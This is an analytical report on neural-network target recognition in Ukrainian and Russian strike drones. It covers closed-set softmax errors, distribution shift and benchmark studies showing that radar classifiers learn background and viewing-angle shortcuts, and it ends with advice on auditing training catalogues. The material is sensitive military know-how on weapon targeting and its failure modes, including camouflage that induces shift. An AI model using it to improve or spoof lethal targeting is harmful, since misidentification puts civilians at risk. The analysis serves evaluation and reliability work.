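# Onboard military recognition models trained on catalogues of enemy equipment: distribution shift and spoofing

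## How onboard recognition works and where armed forces rely on it

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software finds objects in sensor data and assigns them to classes of military interest, such as tanks, trucks, artillery or aircraft. Early radar operators did this by ear, learning to tell one kind of target from another by the sound of the returned signal. Today neural networks do most of this work, and they learn from labelled images instead of following rules written by engineers. A model's catalogue is the set of equipment classes it was trained on, together with the images of each.

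Drones and guided munitions now carry such models on board, mainly because of jamming. Ukraine turned to machine vision because so many of its drones lost the operator's signal before they reached a target, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). A drone with its own camera, computer and trained model can finish the flight without the link. By July 2026, RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, judged that Russian jamming had not kept pace with drones of this kind. The onboard model also replaces some of the pilot's eyesight and judgement with a comparison to its catalogue.

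### From one video frame to an attack

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) report *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) divides automatic target recognition (ATR) into detection, classification and tracking. It draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. On a drone, the sequence starts with a single video frame, a grid of brightness values in which the target takes up very little space. Through a lens with a 60-degree field of view, a seven-metre truck seen side-on from 400 metres covers about 30 of the frame's 1,920 pixel columns.

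A detector network scans the image and proposes rectangular boxes that may contain an object. For each box, it computes one raw number per class in the catalogue, and a formula turns those numbers into a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software then deletes every box that scores below a set threshold. If several boxes overlap on one vehicle, it keeps only the highest-scoring one.

A tracker then matches each remaining box to a box in the next frame, estimates where the object is heading and passes that to the autopilot. It does not need to know the object's class to do this, and some trackers simply follow a patch of pixels. All of this has to run at about 30 frames a second on a small, cheap chip, which is one reason Ukrainian firms, as CSIS found, train small models on small datasets. Finally, either a person decides whether to engage or the software applies a fixed rule, such as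 attacking the highest-scoring truck.

Lowering the threshold reduces misses, where the system fails to report a real target, but increases false alarms, where it reports a target where there is none. A reconnaissance drone can use a low threshold if its operator checks every box, but the same model needs a higher one in a weapon that attacks without supervision.

### What the sensors record

A visible-light camera records reflected light, so its images show colour, texture, markings and shadow, but they get worse as daylight fades. The Hornet, a US-made strike drone that Ukraine uses in large numbers, has one daytime camera facing forward and another facing down, according to *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026). The article, written for the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, draws on Russian examinations of wreckage. Russian sources began reporting an experimental thermal version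 in early spring 2026.

Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that objects give off because they are warm, so they work at night. In thermal images, painted markings mostly disappear and a running engine glows. The American company Skydio told CSIS that the thermal camera on its X10D reconnaissance drone lets an operator judge whether a vehicle has run recently or stands abandoned. The same truck looks different when it is cold and when it is warm, which complicates the task of a recognition model.

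Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwave pulses and combines the echoes collected along its flight path into an image of the ground, by day or night and through cloud. The image records how strongly each spot reflects the microwaves back. Metal corners appear bright, smooth surfaces appear dark, and a grainy noise called speckle covers everything. In *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that people find such images hard to read and that methods from ordinary computer vision do not always work on them. A catalogue therefore needs images from the type of sensor the model will use, because photographs of a tank do not prepare a model for the tank's radar image. Zhou, Liu and colleagues trace the standard radar pipeline to Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre, which in 1993 proposed quickly discarding empty background,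 then looking more closely to separate real targets from natural clutter, and only then classifying the targets by type.

### The catalogue and the closed set

ZIR, a Ukrainian company, sells a module the size of a bar of soap that contains a camera, a computer and a pretrained model. CSIS reported in March 2025 that the model is trained to recognise infantry, civilian automobiles, minivans, trucks, air defence systems, artillery, armoured vehicles and tanks. The training data came from open sources. The Hornet's list of classes is not public. However, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) reported on 30 May 2026 that Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, had told the BBC that the system was trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment.

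ZIR's list includes things that an army would not want to hit. This is useful, because a model with no class for minivans may have to call a minivan something else. It has no choice if it is a closed-set classifier, a model that must assign every input to one of its trained classes. The usual last step in such a model is the softmax function. For raw scores z₁ to z_K over K classes, the confidence score of class i is

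p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K))

where e is about 2.718. Each result is positive, and together they add up to 1.

A model with three classes, tank, truck and artillery piece, might give a picture of a combine harvester raw scores of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 1.65 and 0.37. Dividing each by their sum, 9.41, gives 79%, 18% and 4% (which total 101% because of rounding). The model therefore labels the harvester a tank at 79%, above a threshold of 50%.

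The three shares must add up to 100%, so nothing is left for "none of these". The shares depend only on the differences between the raw scores, so the model can still give a confident answer when the harvester matches all three classes badly. If every raw score were 10 lower, at −8.0, −9.5 and −11.0, the answer would still be a tank at 79%.

Some detectors, including recent versions of YOLO, a popular family of publicly available object detectors, score each class separately. Others include a class for background. Both designs can give an unfamiliar object a low score for every equipment class, but nothing in the training guarantees this.

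### Average precision

Developers usually summarize a detector's performance with average precision, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of reported targets that are real, and recall is the share of real targets that the model reports. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and sufficiently overlaps a human-drawn box around the object. A common rule requires the shared area to be at least half of the total area that the two boxes cover together.

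To compute the figure for one class, evaluators sort the boxes by confidence and work down the list, noting the precision each time another real target turns up. Suppose a test set holds four tanks and the model returns five boxes. From most to least confident, they are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision at the three hits is 1, 1 and 3/4. The fourth tank, which the model missed, counts as 0, so the average over the four tanks is 0.69. Averaging the figures for all classes gives the mean average precision, or mAP, which tends to appear in papers and sales brochures.

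This score is of limited use to a buyer for two reasons. It combines results from every threshold, whereas a weapon in flight uses only one. It also depends on the test pictures, so if they contain hardly any farm machinery, a tendency to raise false alarms over farmland will hardly lower the score.

### Distribution shift

A test score carries over to the field only if the pictures there come from the same source as the pictures in the test. Write x for an image, y for its correct class and P(x, y) for the probability that the two turn up together. There is one such distribution behind the training and test data and another that the weapon meets in use. Distribution shift means that the two differ:

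P_train(x, y) ≠ P_field(x, y)

Often the distribution of input images, P(x), changes while the probability of a class given the image, P(y | x), stays the same. This can happen when there is snow on the tank or fog in the air, or when the manufacturer fits a different lens. In 2026, Russian crews began painting black-and-white stripes on their trucks to try to cause this kind of shift.

Class frequencies can also change while each class looks just as it did in training, so P(y) differs but P(x | y) stays the same. This is easy to overlook because the model still distinguishes the classes as well as before. For example, a hypothetical model might flag 90% of military trucks and wrongly flag 5% of civilian ones. On a test set with 100 of each, 90 of its 95 flags would be right. Among 2,000 trucks on a road where one in twenty is military, it would flag 90 of the 100 military trucks and 95 of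 the 1,900 civilian ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. These numbers are invented, but RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, describes Ukrainian drones attacking trucks on roads that civilian and military vehicles share.

New classes can also appear, meaning that y takes a value outside the catalogue. Examples are the combine harvester and any vehicle that entered service after training finished. A closed-set classifier cannot label these correctly, however clear the picture. A move to a different front or the arrival of harvest time can bring changed inputs, changed frequencies and new classes at once.

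### Degrees of reliance

How much harm a wrong label does depends on what the user leaves to the model. Russia's Molniya, a cheap strike drone made of foam and plywood, leaves recognition entirely to its operator. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026), the operator picks a target on the video and locks on. Onboard vision then follows a moving object that contrasts with its surroundings and corrects the flight path, even if the radio link is lost. Molniya does not distinguish a tank from a car, so it has no catalogue that could be out of date, but the lock can still fail. The Institute for the Study of War cites footage from late January 2024 in which a Lancet-3, a Russian loitering munition (a drone that circles in search of a target and then dives into it), locked onto an armoured vehicle, veered off at the last moment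 and hit a pile of debris.

The Hornet, a drone made by Perennial Autonomy, the company founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, does part of the recognition in software. Shumlianskyi reports that it mostly flies below 200 metres along roads and acquires targets from 300 to 500 metres away on average. The operator's screen shows the type of each detected object, and the operator decides which one to attack. *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front* (Okunev, 2026), published on 16 July 2026 and based on several days with a Hornet crew, reports that the operator then issues a confirm command and places a cursor over the vehicle. The drone locks on and steers itself to impact, even if the driver speeds up or swerves.

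The drone may not need that operator. In *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (Altman, 2026), an officer of Ukraine's First Corps Azov said on 9 June 2026 that the AI in his unit's Hornets and similar drones can recognise a type of target and engage it with no operator involved, though his unit's policy leaves the decision to a person. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence innovation programme, told RFE/RL at about the same time that a human always authorises a strike. *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (Modern Ghana, 2026) reports that the manufacturer declined to discuss the Hornet's piloting system. A source close to the company told Janes (2026) in April that the software on another of its drones, the Bumblebee, proposes targets and the operator chooses among them, and that the company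 does not support fully autonomous selection. If the Azov officer is right, a person remains in the Hornet's sequence because of a unit's rule and not a limit of the machine, and inspecting the hardware would not show which degree of reliance applies on a given day.

A Russian drone designer, Dmitry Kuzyakin, has dismissed the whole matter. In Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026), of 27 October 2026, he describes the Hornet as running preset algorithms for navigation and recognition, with no "smart" AI. He is a partisan witness. Still, a trained network with fixed weights is a preset algorithm, and the Ukrainian military analyst Oleksii Hetman gives a rather similar picture in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*: the software compares the camera image with examples that someone loaded beforehand, and it does not understand the situation as an operator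 would. (Strictly, a network stores what training extracted from the examples, not the pictures themselves.)

Russia's V2U drone is the main candidate for a weapon that selects its target alone. Most public information about it comes from Ukrainian specialists who took apart captured drones, and CSIS relays their findings. The V2U carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms over an estimated 40 to 60 kilometres. It has a Jetson Orin on board, a small Nvidia computer for running neural networks, which reportedly runs YOLOv5, a 2020 member of the YOLO family. Drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile phone network, but those from October and November had no means of outside communication.

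The missing modem is the strongest evidence, because without a link nobody can choose or approve a target in flight. It doesn't prove that the model selects the target, since a drone without a radio could also fly to fixed coordinates and explode there. To support that claim, CSIS relies on the onboard computer, the reported software and the drones' observed behaviour, and in its summary it calls the fielding of a fully autonomous system likely, not certain. CSIS also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route and attacked a gathering of vehicles and civilians. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the incident predates the drones without modems and an operator's involvement is therefore hard to rule out.

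It is also unclear what the V2U recognises. CSIS writes that the network works from contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification", which fits poorly with YOLOv5, a detector that attaches a class label to every box. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War had described a very similar Russian drone, without naming it, that carried a Jetson module and a 3-kilogram warhead and had coloured wings by which the drones of a group could recognise one another. In that account the drone detects, classifies and selects targets and needs no operator to authorise the strike. If the V2U does classify targets, it has the weaknesses of any system that relies on a catalogue, whereas if it goes by contrast and motion, it may attack whatever stands out.

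### How far reliance has gone

Armed forces relied little on onboard recognition in the first half of 2025. In March, CSIS wrote that autonomy, meaning a system reaching its goal with little or no supervision, was not yet present on the battlefield, and that humans still decided whether to engage. Ukraine had begun buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million it built. CSIS also credits autonomous navigation with raising the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. That large claim is based on interviews and concerns steering over the last stretch of flight, so it doesn't measure whether a model can tell a tank from a tractor.

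The Institute for the Study of War reported on 2 June 2025 that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used drones with AI and machine learning at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called it "raw" and said the cameras on first-person-view drones, the small quadcopters that pilots fly by video, could not recognise a target at 500 metres. CSIS had put the average recognition range in combat at 1 kilometre, and up to 2 in optimal conditions. Different cameras may explain part of the gap, but both figures come from people in the industry rather than published trials. Both armies had meanwhile put their effort into drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which jamming does not affect and which need no recognition model.

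A year later, drones that assist an operator were in use at scale. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026) reported on 12 June that Ukraine's Defence Ministry said AI now identified targets in the final phase of flight on its mid-range strike drones. On 2 September a defence source told Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. That is about as many as all the AI-enhanced drones it bought in 2024. The source did not separate guidance from targeting, so it is unclear how often the model found the target and how often it only held a lock on one the operator had found. American soldiers also use the Hornet; Defence Blog's *U.S. Army deploys combat-proven Hornet strike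 drone* (2026) records launches at exercises in Lithuania and Poland in May 2026.

The growth that CSIS had documented on the Russian side by April 2026 was mostly in the simple lock. Every mass-produced Molniya now comes with it, and Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancets. Claims about more advanced systems held up less well. ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, reported a strike on a Ukrainian naval drone, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought a human had flown the final approach. Kronshtadt, another Russian manufacturer, had promoted swarms of cooperating drones since 2021, but CSIS found no public evidence that any had reached the field.

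There is still little evidence of weapons other than the V2U choosing targets without human approval. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) repeats a claim, which it treats as unconfirmed, that Ukrainian forces tested such drones near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 and killed Russian soldiers with them. The claim first became public on 10 June 2026. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, September 2026) reports that a Swedish drone found and bombed a target by itself, using a map that a human had drawn.

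## Checking what the catalogue covers and what the model learned from it

A catalogue of enemy equipment holds whatever pictures an army managed to get. It may have many images of one type from one side and none of another from above, so a buyer needs to know what the images cover. The buyer also needs to know what the model learned from them, because a network can reach a high test score by learning to recognise the field where a tank stood instead of the tank.

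### Where the images come from

In a museum, a photographer can walk around a real aircraft or vehicle and take hundreds of close pictures. But a museum often owns only one example of a type and keeps it in one place, with its engines cold and the same lawn or concrete behind it in every picture. A model trained on these pictures may learn to identify the type by a patch of faded paint or the edge of the lawn.

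Captured vehicles are better material. An army can drive one to different places, warm up the engine and record it with the sensor the weapon will carry. But it will usually have only a few, and some arrive damaged or stripped. If it records them all on its own training grounds, the model will be trained only on examples set against terrain where it will never have to recognise these vehicles.

Public photographs are the easiest to get in bulk. People mostly photograph tanks from standing height in daylight, often at a parade or after the tank has burned out, whereas a drone's camera captures roofs and engine decks. Websites also copy one another's pictures, so the same photograph can end up in both the training set and the test set, which inflates the model's test score.

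Simulation can supply views that nobody has been able to photograph, but the simulated physics contains errors. Drones in combat also bring back footage, some of which an enemy may have planted.

### The bombers in the Poltava museum

The best-known account of a catalogue based on museum pieces concerns Operation Spider's Web. On 1 June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near four Russian air bases and struck bombers on the ground. Several outlets reported that Ukraine had trained the drones' software on Soviet-built bombers at an aviation museum in Poltava.

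Most of these reports lead back to the military blogger Clash Report. Litnarovych's *Museum Bombers Reportedly Helped Ukraine Strike Russian Air Bases* credits it. dev.ua's *AI drones were used to strike Russian air bases* and The Ukrainian Week both quote its claim that Ukrainian military intelligence had scanned Russian bombers the year before and trained an AI system to recognise them and dive on them. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) attributes the story only to "reports". CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* calls the museum aircraft likely training data, but it also relies on open-source intelligence and press reporting.

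One article suggests that the story of the museum training is older than the raid. In *Ukraine Trained AI for Its ‘Spiders Web’ Airfield Drone Attacks*, which Kyiv Post published the day after the attack, Brown (2025) writes that Clash Report had already described the training "in July", which must mean July 2024. He also cites Antikor, a Ukrainian news site, which reported that military intelligence officers took hundreds of pictures of the bombers at Poltava from every angle, apparently in 2023. If Brown's dates are right, nobody invented the story afterwards to explain the hits, but that doesn't show that the drones carried a model trained on those pictures.

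The official accounts give little support for that last step. Military intelligence, which supposedly took the pictures, is a different agency from the Security Service, which ran the raid. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU releases unique footage of special operation 'Spider Web'* describes a mixture of AI and manual control. Some drones that lost their signal switched to a pre-planned route "using AI", and the warhead went off on contact with the target. The statement doesn't mention a museum, and following a route requires no catalogue of aircraft. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that the service's head, Vasyl Maliuk, said each operator had been given one specific plane as a target. He briefed the pilots that day with diagrams of the weak points on each aircraft type, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by UNITED24 Media. Janes judged that operators probably took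 manual control near the targets.

CSIS points out that the footage shows drones striking the places the Security Service had marked in advance. A pilot who had just studied the diagrams would aim at the same places, so the footage doesn't show whether the model or a pilot was aiming. The number of aircraft hit doesn't show this either, and it is disputed. Ukraine claimed 41, while Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* puts the probable losses at about a dozen.

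The lists of aircraft also differ. Litnarovych names the Tu-95MS, Tu-22M3 and Tu-160 bombers, whereas CSIS lists the A-50 radar plane instead of the Tu-160. Grosswald guesses in *The Deep Rear Is Dead* that the training pictures were public. Ukraine could plausibly have photographed the Poltava bombers to train a model, though the evidence is thin. No public evidence shows that such a model chose or steered to a target on 1 June, and CSIS notes that nobody has confirmed any autonomous strike.

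Even if the whole story is true, the catalogue had an obvious weakness. Brown writes that the museum's Tu-95MS is the only one Ukraine still has, so every picture of a Tu-95MS taken there shows the same airframe.

### Two radar benchmarks

When a military catalogue is secret, researchers can instead examine public collections with similar gaps. The standard one for radar is MSTAR, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released in the late 1990s. It contains SAR images of ten types of military vehicle: the T-62 and T-72 tanks, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, three wheeled armoured vehicles, a howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer. Each image, called a chip, is a small cut-out with one vehicle in the middle.

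In the standard MSTAR test, a model trains on 3,671 chips taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees, then classifies 3,203 chips taken at 15 degrees. The depression angle is the angle below the horizontal from the sensor to the target. Neural networks have scored about 99% on this test for several years. The test is mild because the viewpoint changes by only two degrees and the vehicles stand in the same grass field. Only two of the ten classes, the BMP-2 and the T-72, include vehicles in more than one configuration.

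ATRNet-STAR is newer and much larger. It covers 40 civilian vehicle types, from cars to trucks, at depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees and in five scenes. The public version that researchers usually use has 97,375 chips. One of its official tests randomly assigns 70% of the chips to training and 30% to testing. Another uses two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, for training, and a factory area, a city and woodland for testing.

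A network trained on such data uses whatever separates the classes, and nothing in the training favours features of the vehicle over other cues, such as the background. Researchers call reliance on these other cues shortcut learning. In 2004 and 2005 Schumacher and co-workers showed that several recognition methods owed their high MSTAR scores to ground that looked identical in the training and test images, and they warned against expecting the same scores in real conditions.

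### Recognition with the vehicle removed

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how well a model can score on a benchmark without seeing the vehicle. He trained three versions of ConvNeXt-Small, an image network pretrained on ordinary photographs. The first used whole chips. For the second, he blanked out a square around the vehicle in every training and test chip, leaving only background. For the third, he kept the square and blanked out everything else. He trained each version three times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

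| Test | Whole chip | Background only | Square around vehicle only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, random division | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, the blanked square was 96 pixels wide in a 128-pixel chip, which left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time from that frame alone. Accuracy was almost the same with a 64-pixel square, at 74.9%, so the ground that helps identify the vehicle is not limited to the strip next to it.

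The square was the same size in every chip, so it could not reveal the size of the vehicle. Its position might have provided a clue on ATRNet-STAR, where vehicles are not always centred. Shaya therefore trained another version on only the position of the blank area, and it scored 5.2%.

Vehicle shadows may also leak into the "background" score. Radar looking down at a shallow angle casts a long shadow behind a vehicle. At 15 degrees, a vehicle 2.5 metres high has a shadow about 9 metres long on flat ground. If the end of the shadow stuck out of the square, some of the score would come from the vehicle, and Heiligers and Huizing, whose work Shaya cites, got 77% on MSTAR from shadows alone. On ATRNet-STAR this leak can explain little, because a vehicle's shadow should still help in a new scene, and the background-only score there was 6.9%. The same check can't be done on MSTAR because it has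 only one scene.

Splitting ATRNet-STAR randomly into training and test sets probably inflates both the whole-chip and the background-only scores. Shaya notes that two chips of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical, and a random split puts one chip in the training set and the other in the test set for many such pairs. The network may then be recognising a particular patch of ground from the training set.

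The background lowers the model's accuracy in new scenes. The network trained on whole chips scored 96.8% on unseen chips from its training scenes and 22.8% in the three new scenes. With everything outside the square removed, it scored 30.8% in the new scenes and improved in all three. ATRNet-STAR had suggested that the background caused the low scores on this test, and Shaya's 8-point difference measures the effect directly.

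It also shows that the background is only a small part of the problem. The vehicle-square network still fell from 94.7% in familiar scenes to 30.8% in new ones. Some of that fall may again come from the ground, because a typical vehicle occupies a 45-by-45-pixel box inside an 80-by-80 square, so about two-thirds of what Shaya calls "target only" is surroundings. The training data was also narrow, since 29 of the 40 vehicle types appeared only on sandstone. The surroundings can also change the radar image of the vehicle itself, for instance when the signal bounces off the ground or a wall before it returns.

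These figures measure how well a network can identify vehicles from the background alone, not how far an ordinary network relies on it. An experiment by Belloni and co-workers, which Shaya also cites, comes closer to measuring that reliance. They took a trained classifier that scored 98% on MSTAR and removed the ground around the vehicles from the test images. Accuracy fell to 33%, almost as low as when they covered the vehicles instead (27%). Shaya found that the vehicle's square contains enough information for a score of 98.5%, but Belloni's classifier had evidently not learned to identify vehicles without the background. The blank areas may have caused part of the fall, because the classifier had never seen them in training.

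Shaya tested SARATR-X, which its developers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. On whole chips it scored the same as ConvNeXt or half a point higher, but with the vehicle removed it scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, 4 to 6 points more than ConvNeXt. A buyer comparing the two models by their benchmark scores would have missed this difference. Shaya suggests that pretraining on radar images teaches a network a lot about the texture of terrain, though he did not test this. In new scenes, SARATR-X reached 16.8% on whole chips.

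### Gaps in the viewing angle

Shaya next tested what happens when the catalogue has the right vehicle but from a different depression angle. He trained networks on every combination of one, two or three of ATRNet-STAR's four depression angles and tested them at the angles he had left out. Each network got 230 chips per class regardless of the number of angles, so adding angles did not add data. These are the results for networks trained at a single angle. The figures on the diagonal come from unseen chips at the training angle.

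| Trained at | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 88.0% | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| 30° | 58.5% | 87.8% | 71.0% | 30.0% |
| 45° | 47.4% | 71.9% | 89.2% | 41.6% |
| 60° | 29.7% | 38.7% | 49.8% | 82.8% |

Over all the selections, accuracy averaged about 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. A 15-degree gap reduces accuracy much less between 30 and 45 degrees than between 45 and 60, possibly because shadows and the brightest reflections change fastest at steep angles. An evaluator who tests only the middle angles will therefore overestimate the model's accuracy.

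Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. With a gap of 15 degrees, networks trained at one, two and three angles averaged 57.9%, 57.5% and 56.3%. Adding a distant angle could make results worse. For a test at 45 degrees, training at 30 degrees alone gave 71.0%, but training at 15 and 30 degrees gave 63.9%, because less useful images replaced half of the useful ones. The outcome might be different with far more images at every angle, but Shaya did not test this. A supplier's statement that a catalogue "covers several angles" is therefore of little use without the number of images at each.

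The percentages apply to radar and cannot be carried over to cameras, but the catalogue's coverage of depression angles matters for cameras too, because the angle changes quickly during an attack. A drone flying level at 100 metres sees a truck 400 metres ahead at a depression angle of 14 degrees. By the time the truck is 100 metres ahead, the angle is 45 degrees. A catalogue of roadside photographs covers at best the beginning of that approach.

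### One vehicle missing from a full catalogue

A real catalogue is more likely to lack images from above for a few vehicles, perhaps the newest, than for all of them. Shaya imitated this by withholding images at the test angle for ten of the 40 classes and keeping them for the other 30. He repeated the experiment with a different ten each time until he had done this for every class.

Adding images of other vehicles at the test angle made the networks less accurate on the vehicles that still had none. For networks trained on these vehicles only at 15 degrees and tested on them at 60, accuracy was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when all 40 classes had the same gap. With 30 degrees between the training and test angles, accuracy fell from 41.0% to 28.7%, and with 15 degrees it fell only from 71.0% to 68.6%.

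Shaya attributes this to the networks using the angle as a shortcut. If every training image taken from 60 degrees shows one of 30 vehicles, the network can learn that anything seen from 60 degrees is one of those 30. The errors fit this explanation. At the 45-degree gap, the networks assigned 89.5% of the missing vehicles' images to classes that the catalogue did hold at that angle. That is about 98% of the wrong answers, since 91% of all answers were wrong. With random guessing among the wrong classes, the share would have been about 77%.

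Meanwhile the 30 classes with images at the test angle scored 69% to 86%. A trial that used only those vehicles would suggest that the model works well at that angle. An army's model could misidentify a newly introduced air defence vehicle, known from a few parade photographs, as an old and familiar truck whenever a drone views it from above.

Shaya describes such answers as confident misidentifications, but he reports only the class the networks chose, not its score. A closed-set classifier must choose one of its known classes, so a wrong choice alone doesn't prove high confidence. Tests of confidence and of ways to answer "unknown" are needed to determine whether the scores could have warned the user.

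His proposed safeguard works with the existing network. The user generally knows the angle from which the sensor took an image, so software can check how far that angle is from the nearest catalogue image of each candidate class and pass the case to an analyst if the gap is large. That suits a reconnaissance system, but a weapon flying without a communications link cannot consult an analyst and would have to break off. The rule also cannot help with a vehicle that is not in the catalogue.

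Shaya worked alone, and his paper is a preprint that has not been through journal peer review. He tested two main networks, each with one training recipe, plus a small one on MSTAR. The angle experiments used only ConvNeXt and civilian vehicles. All the networks classified chips that already contained a vehicle, whereas a drone's detector must find the vehicle first. The background result on MSTAR is the best supported, because it agrees with about twenty years of earlier work. The missing-entry result comes from this paper alone, although the code is public and anyone with the data can repeat the experiment.

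### Filling gaps with simulated images

Measuring every vehicle from every angle is hardly possible. A vehicle's radar image changes with the viewing angle, the sensor, the ground, the position of the turret, and whether doors are open or a fuel tank has been added. Each of these factors multiplies the number of images required. A simulator can generate images of the combinations from a three-dimensional computer model of the vehicle and label each image correctly.

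Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, tested how well this works for MSTAR's ten vehicles. The team, from the French company Scalian DS and the French defence ministry, trained its models only on simulated images and then tested them on the real MSTAR images.

The comparison used two simulators, MOCEM and Salsa, both developed by Scalian. MOCEM searches the vehicle's shape for flat plates, right-angled corners and other features known to reflect radar strongly, and calculates each reflection with a formula. Salsa sends out many virtual rays, follows them as they bounce off the vehicle and the ground, and adds up what returns. Both simplify the physics because an exact calculation would take too long for thousands of images.

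The team took ready-made vehicle models from the internet, one per class, and deliberately did not adjust them to match the vehicles in MSTAR. An army would often be in the same position, with a rough model of an enemy vehicle and no access to the real one. Each simulator produced a view for every half degree around the vehicle at depression angles of 16, 17 and 18 degrees, for a total of 21,600 images across the ten classes. During training, the software randomly varied the ground, noise, sharpness and vehicle position in each image, and sometimes deleted the brightest points.

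Models classified 80.58% of the real chips correctly when trained on MOCEM's images, 86.35% when trained on Salsa's, and 87.91% when trained on both. The vehicle models and the training method were the same, so the gap of almost 6 points between the simulators comes from how each one simplifies the physics. Combining the two sets helped because the simulators' errors differ, but it added only 1.6 points to the result from Salsa's images alone.

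Training on measured images gives about 99% accuracy, so a model trained on simulation makes roughly thirteen times as many mistakes. Many of these are confusions between similar vehicles. The combined model mistook 20.4% of T-72s for T-62s, and when the team counted both as tanks, accuracy rose to 92.14%. Training a model to distinguish tanks from trucks may therefore require less realistic simulated images than training it to distinguish one type of tank from another.

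One advantage of the 88% score over the 99% is that the models probably recognised the vehicles themselves. The software changed the simulated ground at random from image to image, so the ground could not reveal the class.

In other respects the test was favourable. The simulated sensor had the same characteristics as the real one, and the nearest simulated angle was only one degree from the test angle. Results in earlier work depended heavily on such details. On SAMPLE, another public collection, models trained on simulated images had reached almost 95%, but its makers had carefully matched the computer models to the real vehicles and included views from only part of the circle around them. Camus and colleagues say the result dropped to 66% in slightly less favourable conditions. They also report that a blind trial with other targets and another radar went about as well as their MSTAR test,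 but they give no figures.

Simulation can also introduce its own shortcut. Suppose a developer has measured images of nine vehicles from above but uses simulated images for the tenth. The network could learn to associate a simulated look with the tenth vehicle, just as Shaya's networks apparently learned to associate an angle with certain classes. Real images of the tenth vehicle would not have that look. Neither paper tests this, but a developer can guard against it by simulating all ten vehicles at that angle.

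### Auditing the catalogue and the model

An audit can begin with a table of what the catalogue holds. The invented example below counts daylight images by depression angle and counts thermal images separately.

| Class | Different vehicles | 0–20° | 20–45° | 45–90° | Thermal | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 14 | 2,600 | 900 | 150 | 400 | Field, road, woodland |
| Truck | 30 | 5,200 | 300 | 0 | 0 | Road, parade ground |
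| Rocket launcher | 1 | 800 | 700 | 600 | 0 | Museum |

Both the truck and rocket launcher rows should worry a buyer, even though the truck has the most images and the rocket launcher has the most even spread. All 2,100 pictures of the rocket launcher show one vehicle in one place. Unlike the other two classes, the truck has no images from steep angles. Based on Shaya's missing-entry test, the model would probably misclassify many trucks as tanks or rocket launchers in images taken from above.

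Even this table is too coarse, because it doesn't show whether the 150 steep views of tanks include any in woodland. A full table has a cell for every combination of class, angle, sensor and scene. With eight classes, four ranges of angle, two sensors and five scenes, there are 320 cells, many of them probably empty. The evaluator can mark the cells that the planned use requires and note how many different vehicles each contains, where its images came from and whether they are measured or simulated.

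The evaluator should also check that the test images show different vehicles in different places from those in the training images, because splitting the images at random puts near-copies in both sets. If the supplier refuses to reveal the training data, the evaluator can only test the finished model on new images and treat every unconfirmed cell as empty.

An evaluator who has the data can then repeat Shaya's controls by training two extra models, one on only the backgrounds and one on only the targets, and recording each model's scores in familiar and new scenes alongside the score expected by chance. If the background-only model does well in familiar scenes, the catalogue contains a shortcut. If the target-only model also beats the model trained on whole images in new scenes, the background is lowering the whole-image model's score, and the developer needs pictures of the same vehicles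 in more places.

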